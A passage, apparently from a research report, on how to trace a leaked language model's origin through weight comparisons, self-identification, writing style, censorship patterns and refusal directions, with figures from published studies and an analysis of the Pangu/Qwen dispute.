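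In the same test, Miqu's p-value against Llama 2 70B was again below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, even though the leaked files were quantized. Llama 2 70B's p-value against Llama 3.1 70B was 0.57. The test independently confirms Mensch's statement that Mistral had started from Llama 2, but it doesn't indicate that the developer was Mistral.

Reordering the units of a stolen model defeats this test, as it does direct comparison, so Zhu and colleagues designed another for that case. In the feed-forward layers of Llama and similar models, each hidden unit has weights in two matrices, called gate and up, and anyone who reorders the units has to reorder both matrices in the same way. The analyst pairs the two models' units by their activity in the gate part, then separately by their activity in the up part, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If the models are unrelated, there is no reason to expect agreement.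 This test has no exact guarantee, but its values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and all the related pairs were again below the smallest representable number. The test still detected the connection when Zhu and colleagues retrained a whole feed-forward layer of Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, from random weights, which they did for each of the 32 layers, one at a time. They also found that other changes that leave the output the same break some of HuRef's invariants but not this test.

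The test can also show which parts of a model came from where. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of it and training the rest further. The test identified the layers that Meta had probably kept, and showed that the 8,192 units remaining in the first feed-forward layer came from throughout the original 14,336. But the test can't determine which of two related models was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from a third.

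### Comparing activity inside the models

Two methods from 2026 compare how models process the same prompts instead of comparing their weights. This makes it easier to compare models of different sizes, but the analyst still needs the weight files to record what happens at each layer.

Tang and colleagues follow the vector for the last token of a prompt as it passes through the model. At each layer they record how much the layer changes the vector relative to its length, how that differs from the layer before, and how far the vector has moved since the start. Reordering a vector's entries doesn't affect its length, so it doesn't affect these measurements. They do this for 200 prompts, subtract the average over the prompts at each layer, and calculate the cosine similarity of the results for the two models being compared.

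In ATTNDIFF, Zhang and colleagues use 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each pair, they record how the model's attention changes. They summarize the change in each part of each attention layer by its three largest singular values, which measure the strength of the main patterns in a matrix. They then compare two models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high if prompt pairs that cause similar changes in one model also cause similar changes in the other.

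Tang and colleagues ran both methods, along with direct cosine similarity and HuRef's invariants, on models of known origin:

| Models compared | Direct cosine | HuRef invariants | Attention differences | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Vicuna (370 million more tokens) | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama 2 7B and CodeLlama (500 billion more tokens) | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
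| Llama 2 7B and Sheared-Llama 1.3B (pruned, then trained further) | 0.022 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.885 |
| EvoLLM-JP and WizardMath 1.1, one of three models merged into it | 0.999 | 0.930 | 0.996 | 0.806 |
| Average for unrelated models | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.751 | 0.248 |

The last row matters most. CodeLlama's direct similarity of 0.533 is over fifteen times the average for unrelated models, while the higher score of 0.986 is only somewhat above the unrelated-model average of 0.751 for that measure. Direct comparison fails completely on the pruned model because its matrices have different dimensions from the original's.

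EvoLLM-JP combines the weights of three models that all descend from Mistral 7B. Its direct similarity of 0.999 with WizardMath therefore doesn't show that WizardMath was one of the three, since any light fine-tune of Mistral 7B might score almost as high.

Tang and colleagues tested the trajectory method by comparing 14 models with a pool of 56 from seven families, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. With a threshold of 0.5, the method classified every pair correctly. The unrelated pairs are weaker evidence than 672 independent trials would be, because the models within a family are close relatives and seven families make only 21 pairs of families. If 672 independent trials produced no errors, the true rate of false matches would probably be below 0.5 per cent, but with only 21 trials it could still be as high as 13 per cent.

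On the same pairs and with the same threshold, ATTNDIFF found all the related models but wrongly matched 71 per cent of the unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues had reported much better results from a test of 36 models derived from Llama 2 and 33 unrelated ones, in which a derived model scored higher than an unrelated one 98.8 per cent of the time. Their other figures imply that ATTNDIFF matched all 36 derived models but also 8 unrelated ones at a threshold of 0.25, and that it matched no unrelated models but missed 8 derived ones at a threshold of 0.9. Tang and colleagues wrote their own prompt pairs, which may account for some of the disagreement. Until somebody resolves it, a high ATTNDIFF score is weak evidence unless the analyst has also run the same prompts on many unrelated models.

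Tang and colleagues identified two reasons why internal activity can look alike in unrelated models. First, CKA gives inflated results when there are few prompts and many measurements for each. For two sets of random numbers, with 200 prompts and 8,192 measurements per prompt, CKA was 0.976, and a corrected formula reduced it to 0.001. Second, training evidently makes models more alike, probably because they learn from similar text. Even with the corrected formula, the internal vectors of seven unrelated models had similarities of 0.61 to 0.80, and the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46 when the researchers replaced the models' weights with random numbers.

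FuseLLM's developers trained Llama 2 to imitate the combined predictions of itself and two other models. Zhang and colleagues found that FuseLLM had a direct similarity of 1.00 with Llama 2 but only 0.02 and 0.00 with the other two, as expected if only Llama 2 contributed weights. ATTNDIFF gave 0.80 and 0.79 for the other two, which Zhang and colleagues counted as a success. ATTNDIFF may have detected the imitation, but those scores are also close to the average that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated models.

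A distributor who knows how a method works can train a model to lower its similarity score. Tang and colleagues tried this against their own method with two models. The score fell almost to −1 on the prompts used for the training but stayed above 0.5 on prompts the attacker had not seen. Investigators should therefore keep their prompts secret.

### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how much a comparison of weights depends on the baseline. In July 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues, writing as the Honest AGI Community, claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had derived this model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B and misrepresented its origin. Huawei denied the claim. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, so its feed-forward layers consist of many parallel parts, called experts, and only some of them process each token. Qwen-2.5 14B has no experts, but a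 developer can create them through upcycling, which means copying a model's feed-forward layers several times and training the copies further.

Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the entries in four matrices from each attention layer (query, key, value and output). For each kind of matrix, they listed the standard deviations from the first layer to the last and calculated the correlation between Pangu's list and Qwen's. The correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, with an average of 0.927.

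Two lists of layer-by-layer standard deviations can easily be highly correlated. Suppose the standard deviations in one four-layer model are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and in another 10, 11, 13 and 14. The correlation is 0.99 because both lists rise. Real lists are longer, but neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so a few broad trends can dominate the correlation. Developers who use similar architectures and training recipes could well get similar trends without sharing any weights.

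The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how often unrelated models reach a correlation of 0.927, and the paper provides little information on this. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models, mostly from the Qwen and Llama families, and found that most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, though some within the Qwen family reached 0.9. They gave no error rate or p-values for the correlations. A proper baseline would include many unrelated models with the same number of layers as Pangu, because models of different depths have to be stretched to match, which can alter the correlation.

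The paper has better evidence that the statistic survives further training. The curves for Llama 3.1 70B and Nvidia's fine-tuned version were almost identical, and those for a Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled still resembled the original's. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes the pattern as highly stable across training. This stability means that a model derived from Qwen should score high, but not that every model with a high score derives from Qwen.

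Yoon and colleagues also found that Pangu's feed-forward layers were much more similar to Qwen-2.5 14B's than another Qwen model's were. They called the probability of a coincidence extremely low, but did not calculate it. They cited the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei says it used to train Pangu as proof that their fingerprint survives very long training, but this argument is circular because it assumes that Pangu came from Qwen. To explain why Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, they guessed that Huawei had given the mismatched tokens new random weights, which is possible but is an extra assumption.

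The closest thing to an independent check is *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026), which tested the statistic on more than 110 pairs of other models. Each pair consisted of independent models, models of different sizes from the same series, or models with a common base. Pairs with a common base scored high, as Yoon and colleagues would expect. But the scores of independent pairs overlapped considerably with those of pairs from the same series, including around a threshold of 0.92. Chen and colleagues had rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so this threshold is not comparable with Pangu's 0.927, and their test did not decide the Pangu case.

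Chen and colleagues proposed a replacement based on each matrix's spectrum, its full set of singular values. They take the square root of the sum of the squared singular values for each matrix, then correlate these numbers across layers. This method separated the three groups more clearly and perfectly distinguished pairs with a common base from pairs in the same series. However, the sum of the squared singular values always equals the sum of the squared entries, so if a matrix's entries average about zero, the new number is just the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation. The two methods are therefore almost the same for attention matrices, and the improvement probably comes mainly from including the feed-forward matrices. Their other measure, which compares the directions of the main patterns in each matrix, differs more from the standard deviation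 method, and they use it to tell apart models fine-tuned from the same base.

The 0.927 correlation was a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it is not enough to conclude that Huawei copied Qwen. Both companies have published their weights, so an analyst could make a far more specific comparison. As in Zhu and colleagues' test for reordered models, the analyst would pair the hidden units of Qwen's feed-forward layers with those of each Pangu expert. A clear match would be very hard to explain without copying. Finding no match would be harder to interpret, because 13 trillion tokens is about seventeen times as much further training as Llemma received.

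### Models without a known relative

All these methods require the known model's weights, or at least measurements from them. If the developer trained the leaked model from scratch and never released a related one, an outsider will find no match. The same happens if the model was derived from a private checkpoint, or if somebody altered it too much for the test to detect the relationship. The lack of a match therefore doesn't prove that the developer trained the model from scratch.

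Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, also leaves no match in the weights if the new model starts from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such models as independent. A company that suspects a rival of training on its model's outputs in this way therefore can't prove it by comparing weights.

The developer of a secret model could check a leak against its own files, but others would have to trust the result. In HuRef, Zeng and colleagues proposed that a developer convert its model's invariants into a picture of a dog and publish it with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that the picture came from the model without seeing the weights. Models with the same base would have similar dogs. In a trial, 72 people who compared such pictures gave the right answer 94.7 per cent of the time, although the picture generator occasionally produced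 similar dogs for unrelated models. The scheme would only help with a leak if the developer had already published its picture, and a state secretly training a forbidden model would have no reason to do so.

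## What a model says about itself and how it writes

If comparing weights finds no match, an analyst can still run the model and study its answers. Many chat models will name a developer when asked, but the name is weak evidence on its own. The analyst can also measure patterns in the model's text, such as frequently used words and common ways of opening a reply. These patterns can identify one model among dozens, provided the right model is among those the analyst compares.

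### Asking a model who made it

A language model has no access to a record of its own training. When someone asks who made it, it outputs whatever name its training and input make likely. The input often includes a system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's message, and the operator can write any name there. An analyst who has the model's files can leave out the system prompt, though some chat templates insert a default one.

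Developers also fine-tune their models to give the right name, and they could just as easily train in a wrong one. Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, once named OpenAI as its developer and linked to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed widely shared training data. When Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) later tested Spark for *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, it answered every question about its identity with the same short statement about iFlytek. This answer was no better evidence of Spark's origin than the earlier one, because iFlytek could have trained any model to give it.

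Wrong names can also come from the web, which contains many answers from other chatbots. The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. When asked what model it was, it sometimes answered "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture", according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. *A new Chinese AI model calls itself ChatGPT. Here's why it's happening* (Danshyna, 2024) repeats TechCrunch's explanation that such systems learn patterns from billions of examples. Deliberate distillation, which means training on ChatGPT's answers, would have had the same effect because ChatGPT gives its name in some of them, so the wrong name can't show whether DeepSeek copied those answers on purpose. Google's Gemini-Pro similarly called itself Wenxin, a Baidu chatbot, when users asked in Chinese, and Chinese web text is a much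 likelier source of that name than Baidu's weights.

Li and colleagues put 77 questions about identity to 27 models, and 7 of them (26 per cent) gave at least one confused answer. They stopped questioning a model after its first such answer, so the 26 per cent is not an error rate per answer. The confused models' outputs differed substantially from one another, and Li and colleagues concluded that the confusion came from hallucination rather than copying. This is good evidence against a relabelled copy, but a model could learn a wrong name from a modest number of another model's answers and still write differently.

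Those models are now old, but developers haven't eliminated the problem. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models (27 per cent) named a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), most wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An unknown model that names OpenAI could therefore have come from almost anyone. An obscure company's name would be more informative, because fewer of its chatbot's answers are on the web, but whoever uploaded the model could have added that name with a little fine-tuning.

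A consistently wrong name can still help to identify a model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi. An analyst with an unlabelled model that gives its name as GPT-4 therefore has a small reason to compare it with Phi-3-mini. The question "Who created you?" worked better than "What's your name?" because system prompts affected the answer less.

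### Recognizing a model by its style

An output classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to tell which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model and trained a classifier on 10,000 of each model's answers. The classifier converts a text into a list of numbers, calculates a score for each of the five models and picks the highest. It identified the right model for 97.1 per cent of the remaining answers, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

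To find out what the classifier was relying on, Sun and colleagues altered the texts in various ways and repeated the training and testing on the altered versions:

| What was done to the texts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 |
| Words put in random order | 88.9 |
| Everything removed except formatting, such as headings and bold type | 73.1 |
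| Summarized in one paragraph by another model | 58.1 |
| Letters put in random order | 39.1 |

Word choice evidently matters a great deal, since accuracy stayed high even when the sentences made no sense. But the models also differ in the content of their responses, because otherwise translation would have reduced accuracy more. Changing the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token, made little difference, so an analyst doesn't need to know which settings a service used.

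The classifier was less successful with closely related models. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it picked the right one only 59.8 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Confusing sizes matters less if the aim is to name the developer, but a leaked model may be a version that no classifier has trained on, writing about subjects absent from the training texts. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested that combination in *Who's Behind the Text?*. Their method named the right model family 74 per cent of the time, 9 points better than the best rival method. For a leak, that is a more realistic figure than 97 per cent.

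### Choosing the questions

An analyst who can run the model can ask it questions that models are known to answer differently. Pasquini and colleagues began with about 50 candidate questions and selected eight that worked well together. The candidates included questions about the model's origin, harmful requests that most models refuse in their own stock phrases, and sentences that mix languages. They collected answers from 42 model versions under many system prompts and settings, then tested their classifier on answers collected under prompts and settings not used to train it. It identified the right version 95.3 per cent of the time with all eight questions and 90 per cent with three.

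Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used much simpler questions, such as "Name a smell" or "Name a bird", and asked for one-word answers. The method needs no trained classifier. Parikh asked each of 94 models the same questions several times and counted the answers. If a candidate gave a certain answer *n* times out of *N*, its estimated probability of giving that answer again is

(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)

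where *V* is one more than the number of different answers that all the models gave to the question. The added 0.1 prevents an answer the candidate has never given from ruling it out completely. Multiplying the probabilities for all the questions gives the candidate's overall likelihood, and the method picks the candidate with the highest.

It identified the exact model 92.5 per cent of the time with 40 answers and 54.5 per cent with 10, against 1.1 per cent for guessing. Adding a system prompt reduced accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Parikh also ran a blind test on ten models from another hosting service and identified all ten correctly when using the full set of 96 questions.

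Parikh then checked 96 services that offered open models through the marketplace OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One service advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st out of 94. The model also identified itself as Gemma 4, and the service billed for the number of tokens Gemma 4's tokenizer would produce. The name alone would have been weak evidence, but it agreed with two measurements that don't depend on it. Another service, advertised as DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched a Qwen model by a small margin. The match changed when Parikh repeated the test, so he left that case unresolved.

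### When the true developer is not on the list

A classifier that must choose from a list will name a model on it even if the right one is missing. Suppose an analyst has asked models A and B three questions eight times each, and *V* is 20 for every question. The analyst now puts each question once to an unknown model, which is really a third model, C:

| Question | Unknown model's answer | A gave it | B gave it | C would give it |
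|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a smell | vanilla | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Name a bird | heron | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Name a dessert | flan | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Likelihood of all three | | 0.000121 | 0.000001 | 0.358 |

Parikh's formula gives A a probability of 1.1/10, or 0.11, for each of the first two answers and 0.1/10, or 0.01, for the third. It gives B a probability of 0.01 for each of the three. The answers are therefore 121 times as likely from A as from B, and if the analyst considers only A and B and thought them equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 99 per cent. But A is a very poor match, because if it gives a favourite answer seven times out of eight on each question, it would miss all three favourites only once in 512 attempts. If C had been on the list, its likelihood would have been about 3,000 times A's.

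The 99 per cent is the probability of A given that the answer must be A or B. To avoid the error, the analyst has to check whether the best candidate fits well enough in absolute terms, for example by comparing its score with the scores that new answers from that candidate usually get. If its score is far lower, the right answer is "none of these".

Results from Sun and colleagues show how badly a forced choice can go wrong with real models. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to their five models and retrained the classifier six times, leaving out a different model each time. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's texts to ChatGPT. When they left out DeepSeek, it attributed 76 per cent of DeepSeek's texts to Phi-4. They were measuring similarity, and the method is reasonable for that. If it had been used to identify developers, it would have named OpenAI for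 xAI's model and Microsoft for DeepSeek's, and most of the texts would have supported each wrong answer.

Allowing the answer "none of these" is difficult. A second version of LLMmap compares a model's answers with a database of stored fingerprints, so that users can add a model without retraining the classifier. It was right 91 per cent of the time for models used in its training and 81 per cent for those added later. A separate check for models missing from the database was right about 82 per cent of the time. Pasquini and colleagues regard missing models as a brief problem after each new release, but leaked models may usually be missing, because their developers may never have released them.

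Unknown models are especially hard to recognize as unknown when they are closely related to known ones. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested this with image generators, using 17 as known models and holding out 10 as unknown. Fine-tuned versions of known generators were the hardest to reject. The classifier also confidently attributed three other held-out generators to known ones, including Midjourney 6, whose successor was among the known models.

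### Descendants and imitators

A test of whether one model descends from another must be designed to allow the answer "not derived". *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test. Prompt injection means using specially written text to override a model's usual behaviour. Hu and colleagues used a computer search to find about 300 prompts that each make the base model slightly more likely to begin its answer with one chosen word than with another. A model derived from the base model should keep most of these preferences, while an unrelated model should match them less often.

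To decide how much agreement is enough, Hu and colleagues measured it for models known to be unrelated and set the threshold a certain number of standard deviations above the average. If unrelated models agreed on 55 per cent of the prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, a threshold three standard deviations higher would be 67 per cent. They tried the method on five base models and about 700 fine-tuned or quantized versions of them. When they could see only the text of the answers, they asked each prompt 100 times. For every base model, they detected at least 81 per cent of the derived versions and wrongly flagged at most 1.5 per cent of the models derived from the other four. The false-positive rate is therefore based on few independent families. Like weight comparison, the method requires the base model's weights.

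LLMmap did much worse at this task. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, Hu and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 8 per cent of unrelated fine-tuned models and 56 per cent of unrelated quantized ones. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to rank the possible parents of 22 derived models. The right parent came first in only 5 cases and in the top three in 11. LLMmap's designers had trained it to tell model versions apart, including Llama 3 70B and a fine-tuned version of it, and this training made it more sensitive to the differences between parent and child. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes fingerprints taken from outputs as less reliable than those taken from weights, because outputs are more random and less stable.

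Distillation creates a more basic problem, because a model learns the style of the text it is trained on. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and their classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would score 50. When they fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time. A comparison of weights should have distinguished the first pair and shown that the second pair came from the same base model.

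This makes style useful for investigating distillation, which weight comparison can miss. Ko and colleagues found that, in every case they tested, the known model closest in style to a distilled model was its true teacher. But a resemblance can have other causes. The American company Writer has not said what its Palmyra X5 is based on. Parikh found that its answers were closest to those of Qwen3 235B, and that Qwen's answers were in turn closest to Palmyra's. On average, each question favoured Qwen over the next candidate by a factor of about ten. This fits a model fine-tuned from Qwen, but Parikh points out that it doesn't prove descent, and distillation from Qwen could also make the answers alike.

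The same ambiguity affects attempts to name the developer from ordinary prose. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models could name the model that wrote a single story, news article or opinion piece, without a list of candidates. The texts came from 34 models made by 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35 per cent of those from the other eight companies. The leading models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

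Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. Another possible reason is that the leading models have learned the three most famous companies' styles best and name one of them when uncertain. An open question would then have the same weakness as a closed list. If a leaked model writes like Claude and its weights match no public model, it could be an unreleased Anthropic model or another company's imitation, and collecting more of its prose may not show which.

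## Censorship and refusals as signs of national origin

The political subjects a model avoids can suggest which country's rules its developer had to follow. In China's case, the argument has three premises: the state requires models to avoid certain subjects, developers in China train their models to comply, and developers elsewhere don't. If all three were true, a leaked model that won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests would come from a Chinese developer. Each premise is partly true, but the exceptions include some of the best-known models of recent years.

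### What the Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it opens to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

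The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, describes how to test a model. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and succeeded an early version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, or TC260-003, which the standards committee TC260 published in February 2024. The new standard has a provider prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 for each of 17 risks. Some of these risks are specific to Chinese politics, but many foreign models would also refuse questions about others, such as terrorism and pornography. The assessor picks at least 300 of the questions at random, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

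The provider also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a similar sample. These questions must cover China's system, image, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a provider can't pass by making the model refuse everything about China. On many sensitive subjects, the safest way to pass both tests is probably to train the model to give an approved answer, which an analyst who counts only refusals would miss.

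The 95 and 5 per cent thresholds are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires only that models refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

The standard also gives providers a reason to build censorship into the weights. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers in a test must be free of the listed risks, and the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so filtering the answers afterwards would not be enough. However, the standard applies only to services for the public, so a laboratory that trains a model for a ministry or for its own research doesn't have to pass these tests. The argument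 from censorship is therefore weakest for a secret state model, although governments would especially want to know where such a model came from.

### Censorship in the weights and in the service

Censorship can help identify a leaked model only if it is in the weights, because the leaked files don't include the service's filters. Pan and Xu found, for example, that Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to certain prompts by suggesting a change of subject and erasing the conversation. Someone running leaked weights might never see this behaviour.

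DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has censorship in its published weights. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that on sensitive questions it skipped the reasoning and gave either a stock statement favourable to China or a short refusal. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, after removing any that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful. R1 gave a stock statement to 97.3 per cent of them and refused the other 2.7 per cent. One would expect this pattern from a developer trying to pass both of the standard's tests, although R1 came out before the standard's current version took effect.

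Naseh and colleagues selected questions that R1 censored in English and translated them into other languages. R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81.3 per cent in Korean and 61.2 per cent in Farsi. Because of how the questions were selected, these figures don't measure how often R1 censors political questions in general. The researchers also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects, but only two thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward.

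Many Chinese models avoid discussing Tiananmen, so the form of these answers is better evidence of a specific origin than their subject. A leaked model that skipped its reasoning and repeated R1's stock statements would resemble R1 in particular. A low censorship rate doesn't rule out DeepSeek, even though it developed the most heavily censored models. Its V3 model, which contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4 per cent of the 10,030 questions.

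An analyst should compare leaked weights with other weights run locally, since a hosted service may add its own restrictions. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI warned that tests of the hosted services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

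### Comparing models from different countries

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events that China had censored on social media. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than the country of origin.

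The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or a general tendency to refuse can't fully explain it. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was also the only one from before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may also explain the difference. They don't claim to have proved causation. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones.

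CAISI measured agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions rather than refusals. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models. The test used 190 questions, according to iHLS, a technology news site. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives DeepSeek V3.1's rate of agreement as 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI is not neutral, since the American commerce secretary used the report to argue against relying on foreign AI, but Pan and Xu found a difference in the same direction.

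In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An analyst who tests only in English could therefore miss most of the pattern. These scores aren't comparable with those for V3.1 because the questions differed. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, however, reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The effect of language evidently depends on the model or on the service's filters. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no censorship scores, so they don't show whether newer models behave the same way.

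### Similar behaviour in models from elsewhere

American models also show some of the same influence. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. She also described a study in Nature that found evidence of Chinese state media in AI training data. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of this bias in every model it evaluated. A model can pick up Beijing's positions from Chinese text even if its developer has never dealt with a Chinese regulator, so agreement with those positions is weaker evidence of Chinese origin than an abrupt refusal or a stock statement.

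Refusals can also mislead if the questions are badly chosen. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting, so an American model would have looked heavily censored by this test.

A better test changes only the country in a request. Suppose an analyst asks a model to write 20 leaflets for peaceful marches in Chinese cities, then the same 20 for cities in France. If the model refuses 14 of the Chinese versions and 2 of the French ones, general caution about protests can't explain the difference. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) used this approach on ten models. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional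 place. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilize people, even for peaceful activities in support of the government. This pattern closely matches the Chinese rules' focus on social mobilization and is unlikely to come from web text by accident. The difference between countries also appeared in open-weight models, but the experiment could not show which stage of development had caused it.

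Another useful sign is Chinese Communist Party messaging in answers to questions that aren't about China. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, asked models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to the party's messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter.

Refusals and omissions may also hint at origins outside China. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found refusals or omissions in models from every group, mostly suited to the provider's domestic audience. However, a provider may avoid a subject because of its customers or its own policies rather than a law. The language of the question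 can also mislead. The think tank CEPA described an audit in which DeepSeek gave some Kremlin-aligned answers about the war in Ukraine when asked in Russian. An analyst who saw only those answers might have suspected a Russian developer.

### Refusal directions inside a model

A separate, nonpolitical method uses refusals to establish lineage. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in these numbers controls whether a model refuses. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) used this direction as a fingerprint.

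Xu and Sheng gave each model about 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the harmful prompts, subtracted the average for the harmless ones and scaled the result to length 1 to get a refusal direction. For example, in a layer with only four activations, the averages might be (5, 4, 1, 2) for harmful prompts and (2, 0, 1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0, 0), which has length 5, so the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). They then averaged these directions over the middle layers and compared models by cosine similarity.

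Xu and Sheng tested 76 models derived from six base models by quantization, fine-tuning, merging or adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights). The method identified the right base model every time. Independently trained models had similarities close to zero. Xu and Sheng state that ordinary derivatives stay above 0.80, but their results include 0.68 for a fine-tuned model and 0.67 to 0.79 for merged ones, which is still far above the scores for unrelated models. Two models that had lost their safety training through deliberate attacks still scored about 0.5. Pruning lowered similarity further, to around 0.3 between one Llama derivative and its relatives.

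In a smaller test of 48 derivatives, HuRef, which uses weight invariants, was also right every time, so refusal directions have not been shown to be more accurate. They may also be easier to hide. Reordering the entries of the token vectors does not change HuRef's invariants, but it could turn the toy direction into (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), which has zero similarity to the original. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they did not test attacks aimed at their method.

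Two models with a high similarity probably share an ancestor, regardless of which questions they refuse. Two unrelated Chinese models could refuse exactly the same questions about Tiananmen and still have a similarity near zero, because their separate training runs gave their internal numbers different roles.

### When the base model and the developer come from different countries

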